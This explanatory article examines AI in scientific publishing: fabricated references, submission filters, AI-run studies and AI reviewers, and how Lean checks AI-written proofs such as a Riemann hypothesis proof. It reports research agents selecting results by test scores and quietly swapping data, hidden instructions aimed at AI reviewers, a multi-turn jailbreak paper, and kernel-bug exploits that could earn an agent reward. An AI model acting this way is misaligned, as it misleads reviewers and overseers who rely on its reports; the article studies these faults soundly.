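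The share of papers with fabricated references has risen tenfold but is still only one in 277 (0.36%), whereas Kobak found signs of AI-assisted writing in most biomedical papers. The Next Web also cites earlier estimates that language models invent 30% to 69% of the biomedical references they generate. If those estimates are roughly right for current models, most authors who use AI must be checking its references or finding their own, so looking for fabricated references catches only the most careless users.

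GPTZero, which makes an AI detector, ran similar checks on machine-learning conference papers and found fabricated references in about 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 and in 50 of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The NeurIPS figure covers accepted papers and the ICLR figure covers submissions, so comparing them cannot show a trend, although Applied Symbiotic Intelligence takes them as a sign that the problem is accelerating.

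Fabricated references are easy to detect because checking whether a reference exists doesn't require understanding the paper. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier, which Crossref lists in a public register. Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* sets a limit of ten records a second for users who supply an email address. The papers in the *Lancet* audit had about 50 references each, so a journal could look up a typical reference list in about five seconds. Referees rarely check references one by one, because they concentrate on the study itself and the invented entries look normal. A person still has to examine whatever the software cannot find, since a search may also fail for a real book or a misspelt title. In the ICLR sample, people confirmed 50 of the 90 papers that GPTZero's software flagged.

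An invented reference shows that no author checked it. Dietterich goes further and says that "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is a sensible rule for a moderator with a long queue, but an invented reference does not show that the paper's main claim is false. If a model adds a non-existent paper to the survey of earlier work in a mathematician's introduction, the proof is unaffected unless it relies on a theorem from that paper, in which case it has a gap. Genuine references are even weaker evidence that a claim is true, because someone who makes up data can easily cite real papers. Once journals check references routinely, anyone who wants to deceive them will check their own references before submitting.

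### The errors of each method

Caps and reference checks are two of the ways in which journals and servers decide which papers deserve a person's attention. All the common methods make mistakes in both directions:

| Method | Poor papers that get through | Good papers delayed or turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on submissions | Two a month per person, or more if coauthors take turns | Those by productive authors who upload their own work |
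| Endorsement | Those by established authors or their friends | Those by people who know nobody in the field |
| Submission fee | Those by anyone who can pay, including paper mills | Those by authors without funding |
| Desk rejection | Those with a polished opening and little behind it | Unusual or badly written ones, and those by unknown authors |
| AI detector | Poor human work, and AI text that someone has rewritten | Sound work with AI-polished English |

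AI detectors are the least suitable tools for rejecting papers automatically, because they detect AI-assisted writing, which most journals and servers permit. If detectors had flagged about a third of October's submissions, the rate unslop found for new papers, moderators would have had to examine about 14,000 papers, or nearly 50 each. Many would have been by researchers who had only asked a chatbot to correct their English. arXiv uses detection software to flag suspect papers, but it suspends authors only on direct evidence. Detectors also go out of date quickly. Sigurðsson says the difficulty is the work of testing and installing tools that won't be useful for long, because AI models change and users adapt.

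Endorsement and desk rejection are the methods most likely to turn away a true finding by an unknown author. Figures from ICLR's organisers give some idea of how often this might happen. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to referee. The conference desk-rejected a quarter of them and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, yet the organisers say many of these submissions were excellent.

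Suppose the conference accepted 30% of the papers with an author on the committee. Out of every 1,000 submissions, 200 would have no qualified author, 150 of those would reach referees and about 22 would be accepted. Refusing all 200 would spare the referees 150 papers but lose those 22. For 2027, ICLR instead limited each author to one paper without a qualified author, so newcomers can still submit. The organisers acknowledge that newcomers may offer senior researchers authorship to get around the limit.

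arXiv's endorsement rule does not guarantee a newcomer even one hearing. Imagine that someone outside academia had obtained the same queueing theory proof as Harlev, from the same model. Harlev has a supervisor and colleagues who could endorse a first paper. The outsider would have to persuade a stranger to read the proof, and the stranger would have good reason to expect that it was worthless. arXiv knows how many papers it rejects, but it cannot know how many correct results never reached it because their authors had no one to endorse them.

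## Can referees tell a sound AI-run study from an unsound one?

Papers that get past these filters go to referees, who miss many errors even in papers by people. AI-run studies are harder to check because their faults may lie in code that nobody has read or in failed runs that the paper leaves out. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where an AI system can carry out a whole study on a computer.

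### The AI Scientist

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with university researchers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model first proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan, then searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to existing work. The system then writes code and runs the experiments as a branching search. It tries to repair programs that crash and writes variations on those that work, and a language model picks the most promising variations to develop further.

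The system then writes the paper from its notes and plots, searching the literature for citations. Finally, a component called the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject the paper. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, one of the developers, estimates that a paper takes up to 15 hours and costs around $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

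In 2025 the developers of the AI Scientist submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop on negative results. The organisers had agreed to this, and the referees knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The developers then withdrew the successful paper, as they had planned. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that the organisers never did the final meta-review, which could in theory have rejected the paper, though they later said they would very probably have accepted it. *Nature* published the developers' account of the system and the test in March 2026.

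The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into such a venue. The three papers were also unrepresentative of the system's output. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers chose three of about forty generated ideas, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript from each set unedited. They were testing whether the system could produce one paper that passed peer review, so the result does not show how often it would.

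The developers also examined the code behind the successful paper and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data. The study tested whether a change to training helps neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. A network that has already seen much of the test data can do well from memory, so the overlap could seriously affect the results. Yamada and colleagues reproduce two of the three referee reports and summarise all three, and neither the reproduced reports nor the summaries mention the overlap. Someone reading only the manuscript would have had little chance of noticing it.

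The manuscript also described the change to training unclearly. The developers warned that readers might think the change applied to the network's internal memory, when the code applied it to the inputs. The referee who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake when summarising it.

### Zochi and Agents4Science

A system called Zochi has passed a harder test. Intology's *zochi publishes a paper* announces that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted one of Zochi's papers for its main proceedings in 2025. The paper describes a way to get chatbots to break their safety rules gradually over a conversation. Its meta-review score put it in the top 8.2%, and ACL had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before.

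Intology, which developed Zochi, says people supplied only the general topic of the research. But people also verified all the results and code before submission, made the figures and wrote the replies to the referees. The acceptance is much better evidence of quality than the workshop result, but it does not show that the referees would have noticed incorrect results.

Some conferences have responded by restricting how authors can produce papers. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must say how they used AI. ICLR also holds authors and referees responsible for anything a language model writes for them. Sui admits that conferences usually cannot detect AI-written papers reliably. Even if they could, the ban would exclude sound AI-run studies along with unsound ones.

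Agents4Science, a Stanford conference that required AI first authors, met online in October 2025. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that it received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three AI models reviewed the other 253. A human expert also read each of the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 out of 6, and the organisers accepted 48.

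The organisers' software flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 56% of the complete submissions. It also found attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers in two papers, for example with hidden instructions. Authors complained that the models wrote faulty code and overstated weak results. Papers in which AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage, by the authors' own estimate, made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. This suggests that human involvement helped, although the estimates are rough and the authors who stayed involved may have been better researchers. None of these checks involved rerunning an experiment, so they could not establish how many of the 48 accepted papers were right.

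### Four hidden faults

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined what such systems do before they write the paper. They tested the second version of the AI Scientist and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a problem to make sure that it was not in the underlying models' training data. A program has to work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", and then identify which new sequences obey it.

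Luo and colleagues first looked for a biased choice of benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods. A method can look better than it is if its inventor tests it only on easy datasets. The team offered the systems 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under meaningless names, gave the best previous score on each and asked them to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, even though the order changed every time. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it could see the previous scores, compared with 18% when it could not.

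The second fault was data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training, as may have happened in the workshop paper. To test for this, the researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a perfect method should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest the system had used the test labels. They found no sign that either system had done this. But in four of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist reported accuracies between 97% and 100% after replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated. Its papers did not always mention the substitution.

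The third was misuse of metrics, where a researcher reports only the measure that makes a method look best. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to those with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that results would look worse on one of the measures. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one, including the ten in which it made the results look worse. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead. The systems seem to have chosen measures arbitrarily rather than to improve their results, but a reader of the resulting paper would not know that the study had departed from its instructions.

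The fourth fault was selection after seeing the results. Suppose a system invents 20 methods for answering 1,000 yes-or-no test questions, and every method amounts to random guessing. Each will get 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, and has about a 3% chance of getting 530 or more. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. With 100 methods, it rises to about 95%.

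If the paper describes only the winning method, the referee sees a score of 53%, which would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the system had tried no other method. On 1,000 new questions, however, the winner would probably get about 500 right. To interpret the score correctly, the referee needs the attempt count, which is the number of methods the system tried, including its failures.

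Machine-learning researchers guard against this by choosing the winner on separate validation data and using the test data only once, at the end. To find out whether the AI systems did the same, Luo and colleagues ranked sets of five candidate studies from best to worst. They then swapped the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and vice versa. A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen as before. The share of trials in which the AI Scientist picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results rose from 0% to 49%, and for Agent Laboratory it rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were therefore using test scores to decide which studies to take forward.

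### What an auditor can find

Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 AI-run projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Where a fault was too rare, they inserted it by hand. The model judged the projects first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

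| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites newer figures from the same team: 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with the additional material. An experienced human referee might do better than a language model when given only the paper, but the study did not test this. Human referees can't see discarded runs in a manuscript either, so the logs would probably help them too.

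Even with the logs and code, the auditor is not reliable enough to reject papers on its own. In the original study, it caught 78% of the faulty projects but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of every 1,000 submissions had a given fault, it would correctly flag 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the others. Fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right, and someone would have to check each one. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-run study and audit them for such faults.

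### AI systems as referees

Many human referees already use AI to write their reviews. Pangram, which makes an AI detector, ran it on all the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some AI involvement. As a control, Pangram ran the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT.

The 21% figure is still uncertain. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares Pangram's detector with a second one on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's detector classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and the other only 5%, and nobody knows the true share. The detectors differ mainly in whether they classify a review as written by a model or only polished by one. Both found some AI involvement in more than half of the reviews.

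Conferences have started to punish referees for careless or forbidden use of AI. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that ICLR may reject a referee's own papers if their reviews contain false claims or invented references. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, used watermarked PDFs to catch referees who used language models after agreeing not to. It flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result, according to Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*.

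The quality of AI reviews is disputed. Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's judgments with actual ICLR decisions and found it about as accurate as human referees. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of a reviewer's success rates on accepted and rejected papers. The Automated Reviewer scored 66% on papers from 2025. The human figure was also 66%, and came from a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers.

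The Automated Reviewer and the human committees make very different kinds of mistakes, which this average does not show. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the corresponding figure for the human committees was 17%, so the Automated Reviewer looks considerably worse at keeping unsound work out. At a conference that accepts 320 of every 1,000 submissions, it would accept about 620. The human committees made the opposite mistake more often, rejecting about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted.

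Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. The comparison probably favours the human reviews, since the committee may have discounted reviews that looked AI-generated. A committee's decision is also only a rough guide to whether a paper is sound.

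AI reviewers are also easy to manipulate. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 papers without any new experiments, for about $0.25 each. This raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers often recommended accepting papers with fabricated results, even after noting concerns about the papers' integrity. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports acceptance rates of up to 82% for such papers, depending on the set-up.

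These results also cast some doubt on Lu and colleagues' finding that the AI Scientist's papers improve as the underlying models do, since that finding is based on the Automated Reviewer's scores. Newer models probably do run better experiments, but they also write better prose, and Baumann and colleagues' experiment suggests that better prose could explain some of the increase in scores.

### Checking facts instead of giving scores

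AI reviewers seem more useful for finding specific errors. At Agents4Science, one noticed that a paper reported R², a measure of how well a model fits the data, as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A person can confirm a discrepancy like this in a minute, so a false alarm wastes little time. Nobody can confirm in the same way that a paper deserves a score of 6. Baumann and colleagues recommend AI for tasks whose output is easy to verify, such as finding invented references, and oppose using it to produce reviews.

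A large trial at AAAI, another AI conference, gave authors AI-generated reviews alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) puts the cost at less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, referees and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. The survey measured opinions, and an author may not be able to tell whether a plausible criticism is correct.

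Human scores can also be unreliable. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) reports the results of the NeurIPS experiment, in which a second committee would have changed 23% of the decisions and replaced about half of the accepted papers. Baumann and colleagues argue, however, that different human referees make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a committee combines their views. AI reviewers are more likely to share their mistakes. In a test on 60 papers, their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. If every referee relied on similar models, an author who found a way to get a high score from one could probably get high scores from all of them.

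This is a good reason not to let AI reviewers decide which papers to accept, but a weaker reason not to use them to find errors, since a person can check each error they report. That check is essential because existing error-finding tools can have false positive rates as high as 35%. NeurIPS 2026 is testing how much AI assistance helps by randomly assigning referees to work without it, with open-ended help, or with structured help. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from.

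### What passing peer review shows

Passing peer review shows that a few readers in the field found an AI-run study relevant and saw no flaw serious enough to reject it. This is some evidence of quality, and stronger evidence at a selective conference than at a workshop. But a different committee would often have chosen differently, so one acceptance is weak evidence about the paper and even weaker evidence about the system that wrote it.

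Acceptance is even weaker evidence that the experiments happened as described. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an independent test by Beel and colleagues in which five of an automated system's twelve experiments failed, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. A referee who saw only those four manuscripts might not have noticed, because an invented number can be consistent with the text around it. *FARS* (2026) describes how the developers of a newer system accounted for this problem. They recruited human experts to review the system's papers and also checked each paper against the materials from which the system had produced it.

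## Can a computer establish a theorem that nobody has yet read?

Mathematics should be easier to check than an AI-run experiment, because a referee can see the whole proof. But proofs can be long and difficult, and mathematicians routinely rely on results they have never checked themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck". Even the author of a proof can be unsure of it. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, challenged others to formalise one of his theorems. According to slides by Lean's developers (2026), he had been obsessed with its proof for much of 2019 and still had small doubts about it.

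A formal proof is written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. A computer can therefore establish a theorem whose proof nobody has read, as long as someone has read the theorem's statement and the checking program, such as Lean, works correctly. Meeting both conditions takes more care than the phrase "checked in Lean" suggests.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. In Lean, a statement is a type, or category of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

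Suppose a mathematician has a proof that some number is divisible by 6, and a library contains a function that turns any such proof into a proof that the number is divisible by 3. Applying the function to the first proof produces the second. To check this step, a program only has to confirm that the function takes a proof of divisibility by 6 and was given one. The proof of a hard theorem is the same kind of object, but with many millions of parts.

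Mathematicians, and now language models, don't write such large objects by hand but use short commands called tactics to search for and assemble them. Lecture notes from a course at MIT call this "untrusted search", because the result still has to pass the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks whether each step is valid. If a tactic has a bug or a model guesses wildly, the kernel should reject the result. The check is therefore the same whether a person or an AI system found the proof.

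Lean proofs start from the rules in Lean's kernel and three standard axioms. The first makes any two statements equal if they imply each other. The second allows a proof to pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third allows it to treat objects as equal if they are equivalent in some chosen sense. These assumptions are close to those of ordinary mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Werner, which showed how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate such a theory into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

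A single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The list shows whether the author has added an axiom or used "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile.

Most proofs also draw on Mathlib, Lean's shared library, whose definitions human experts have reviewed. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib's 2.5 million lines. Until recently, people wrote almost all formal proofs. The formal proof of Hales's own subject, the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. An AI system can now supply a formal proof with a claim, but the proof may be far longer than anyone will read.

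### Four questions about a formal proof

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask before believing that a computer has checked an AI-generated proof. They appear in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
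3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the question about the statement with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A careless author might write in Lean that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. That statement is false because zero is a natural number in Lean, and setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code that defines the statement still compiles, because a false statement can be well formed, but nobody can write a proof of it that compiles.

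That mistake would come to light as soon as someone tried to prove the statement. A mistake that leaves the statement true but makes it easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be a multiple of 4, Fermat's seventeenth-century argument about fourth powers would be enough to prove it. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but nobody would have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. About 38 of the Lean files in OpenAI's bulk release of October 2026 do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany, although OpenAI never said that they did.

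Learning to read a short formal statement does not take long. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough preparation to check with confidence that an AI system had formalised Taylor's own papers correctly. This is a favourable case, since authors know what they meant to say. There is some evidence that descriptions of proofs are wrong more often than the proofs themselves. *The Footprint Moved*, published on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI agents, applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files on the site. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved.

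The statement is much harder to check if it depends on definitions that Mathlib lacks. A recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of new code for the statement alone. The classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty for a finished proof. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The classification says that each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the proof, which takes up about 15,000 pages as written by mathematicians.

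Axiom's statement of the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it.

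This argument has some merit, though it sounds circular. Suppose the code defined the Monster, the largest sporadic group, wrongly, so that it described some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could have no valid proof. But a proof doesn't protect against a definition that is too broad. If one of the families accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true. Only someone who read the definitions, or noticed that the proof was suspiciously easy, would catch the mistake.

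### Compiling the code and comparing the statements

Compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled there, but few mathematicians could have repeated the check on their own hardware. Whether a proof compiles can also depend on the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files did not compile under the latest release until someone repaired them.

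Few people had seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so the formal proof added little confidence. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think the proof's code probably has little lasting value, because other mathematicians are unlikely to build on it. They contrast the Fermat proof with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, where the written proof was mostly incomprehensible and the Lean version gave mathematicians their main reason to believe the result.

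Code that compiles may still prove something other than what it seems to prove. For example, a file deep inside a large project could redefine a familiar term, so the final theorem looks right but means something else. In the Lean reference manual, the developers classify a proof as "malicious" if it might mislead the user or exploit a bug, and they put all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that class. This is a precaution and doesn't imply anything about what any particular system was trying to do.

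The manual recommends checking such proofs with the program Comparator. Someone who wants a proof writes a challenge, a short file with gaps where the proofs should go, and the author supplies a solution that fills the gaps. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* gives a small example in which the challenge leaves gaps for a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the solution supplies 38 and the proof. For a famous conjecture, the challenge fixes the statement and leaves only the proof open. Comparator confirms that the solution proves the same statement, with the same underlying definitions, and uses only the permitted axioms, so a person has to read the challenge but not the solution.

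### When the checker is wrong

The obvious objection is that a kernel, like any program, can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. But the disproof was invalid, because it relied on the kernel missing a check.

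Such a bug threatens every theorem, since it lets someone prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a clear report. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nanoda had failed for an unrelated reason. Kumar had used a week-old copy of nanoda, and Bailey's project had since fixed the bug that let the disproof through. The disproof therefore needed a different bug in each program. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger both, but someone searching for a way past both checkers could find them.

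AI has made that search easier. According to the Lean release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found another fault in the kernel with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it a week before the Collatz bug came to light. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a model specialised in security to find several more.

Some mathematicians also worried that an AI agent might look for a bug in the kernel because that could be easier than proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an agent try this without being told to. That is reassuring, but developers train these agents to get proofs accepted, and an agent would get the same reward for a working exploit as for a proof.

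Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the trouble lies in Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that a kernel should contain as few rules as possible. In Isabelle and its relatives, programmers work outside the kernel to build more complicated things, such as recursive functions, from a few basic principles. A mistake there makes something fail but cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel does much more of this work itself, so it has more places where a bug could do serious damage.

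Paulson also doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. They require Lean to store complete proof objects, which use a lot of memory, and he knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed.

The argument for a small kernel is strong, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler ones. The argument against independent checkers became weaker two days later, when de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the additional bugs Selsam found. This shows that a second program, written separately, can catch mistakes in the first. But the bugs came from a deliberate search, so they don't show that nanoda has ever kept anyone from accepting a false theorem in practice.

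A better defence is a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, began work on one in late July while on leave. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the resulting checker, con-leche, as the first kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

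The proof translates Lean's logic into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each object of the type becomes a member of that set. A contradiction, such as 0 = 1, becomes the empty set. Anything con-leche accepts as a proof of a statement must correspond to a member of that statement's set. The empty set has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof that 0 = 1. This argument rules out programming mistakes in the checker. It also rules out a contradiction in Lean's logic itself, provided that set theory contains none.

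The consistency proof applies to con-leche as written, but a computer runs a compiled version, and the compiler could have a bug. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and used another tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both compilers.

Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. But a false theorem would get through only if a fault in the official kernel had invalidated that proof and con-leche also erred on the theorem. By mid-October, Lean came with both new kernels, nanoda, and a fourth checker called lean4lean, and users could run them all with one command.

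### The Riemann hypothesis

These tools soon faced a much larger test when, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and an archive of about 17 million lines of Lean, which included around 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no explanatory comments. Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He said that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A referee would therefore have had no paper to read and no author who could explain the whole proof.

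Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The function equals zero at every negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on), and mathematicians call these the trivial zeros. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. Mathlib's version fits on two lines of code and is the same, except that it also explicitly excludes s = 1.

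The condition that s is not 1 shows how much care even two lines can require. In ordinary mathematics ζ(1) has no value, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The formal statement of the hypothesis that David Loeffler first announced lacked this condition, as Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out. If the assigned value had been zero, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and the statement would have been false only because of that value. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* gives the value as about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference.

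Loeffler and Michael Stoll described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before Alpöge's release. Experts had therefore examined and discussed it long before a proof existed, and nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

Within hours of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT was publishing the results of a series of checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records these times for 20 November:

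| Check | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules, the files that make up the proof | 16:43 | No errors |
| Rechecking every module with Lean's kernel | About 18:17 | No rejections |
| nanoda | 19:05 | Accepted after 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | 21:19 | Accepted after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche's comparison of the statements | 21:19 | All five main theorems matched |
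| lean4lean | About 21:55 | Accepted all 175,187 modules |

Five of the modules at first exceeded lean4lean's step limit, and passed when Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, so their failure was not evidence of a mistake in the proof.

Sutherland also audited the axioms and found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard ones, and that nobody had added any others. The 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, so Alpöge's code could not have relied on an altered version of the library.

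To compare the statements, members of the Lean community wrote a challenge that contained the five theorems without their proofs and imported only Mathlib. Con-leche confirmed that the release proved exactly those theorems. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so hidden code could in principle interfere with a checker running alongside it. The checkers therefore worked from an export, a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes that contained the finished proof and nothing that could run.

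Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company that employs Alpöge, and Claude had also written con-leche. A sceptic might reasonably want evidence that depends less on one company's model. Such evidence exists, because Bailey's nanoda accepted the proof, and dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same export. Sutherland published the files, so anyone with Lean, about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space could repeat the checks without compiling anything.

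On 21 November, about 21 hours after Sutherland's build finished, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. It answers each of Buzzard's four questions, expresses "full confidence" in the result, and names Comparator and con-leche as independent tools that had compared the statements.

The certification slightly overstated what had been checked. It lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that this run had still not finished on the morning of 22 November. The final stages of Comparator, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, had not finished either. The overstatement was small because the official kernel had already accepted every module in its compiled form. By then con-ron had also accepted the export, and no program had rejected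 it.

The certification covers the Riemann hypothesis itself. Three of the other theorems in the release extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of similar functions that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The release came with its own statements of these theorems, so they had not had the same scrutiny as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They are only a few lines long, but two of them would be false if they were not restricted to s with real part greater than 0, since some of these functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0.

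On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a much shorter version of the proof. Its most compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original, and Sutherland built and checked that edition too. Most of the 17 million lines were evidently unnecessary, but they did not make the original proof any less valid.

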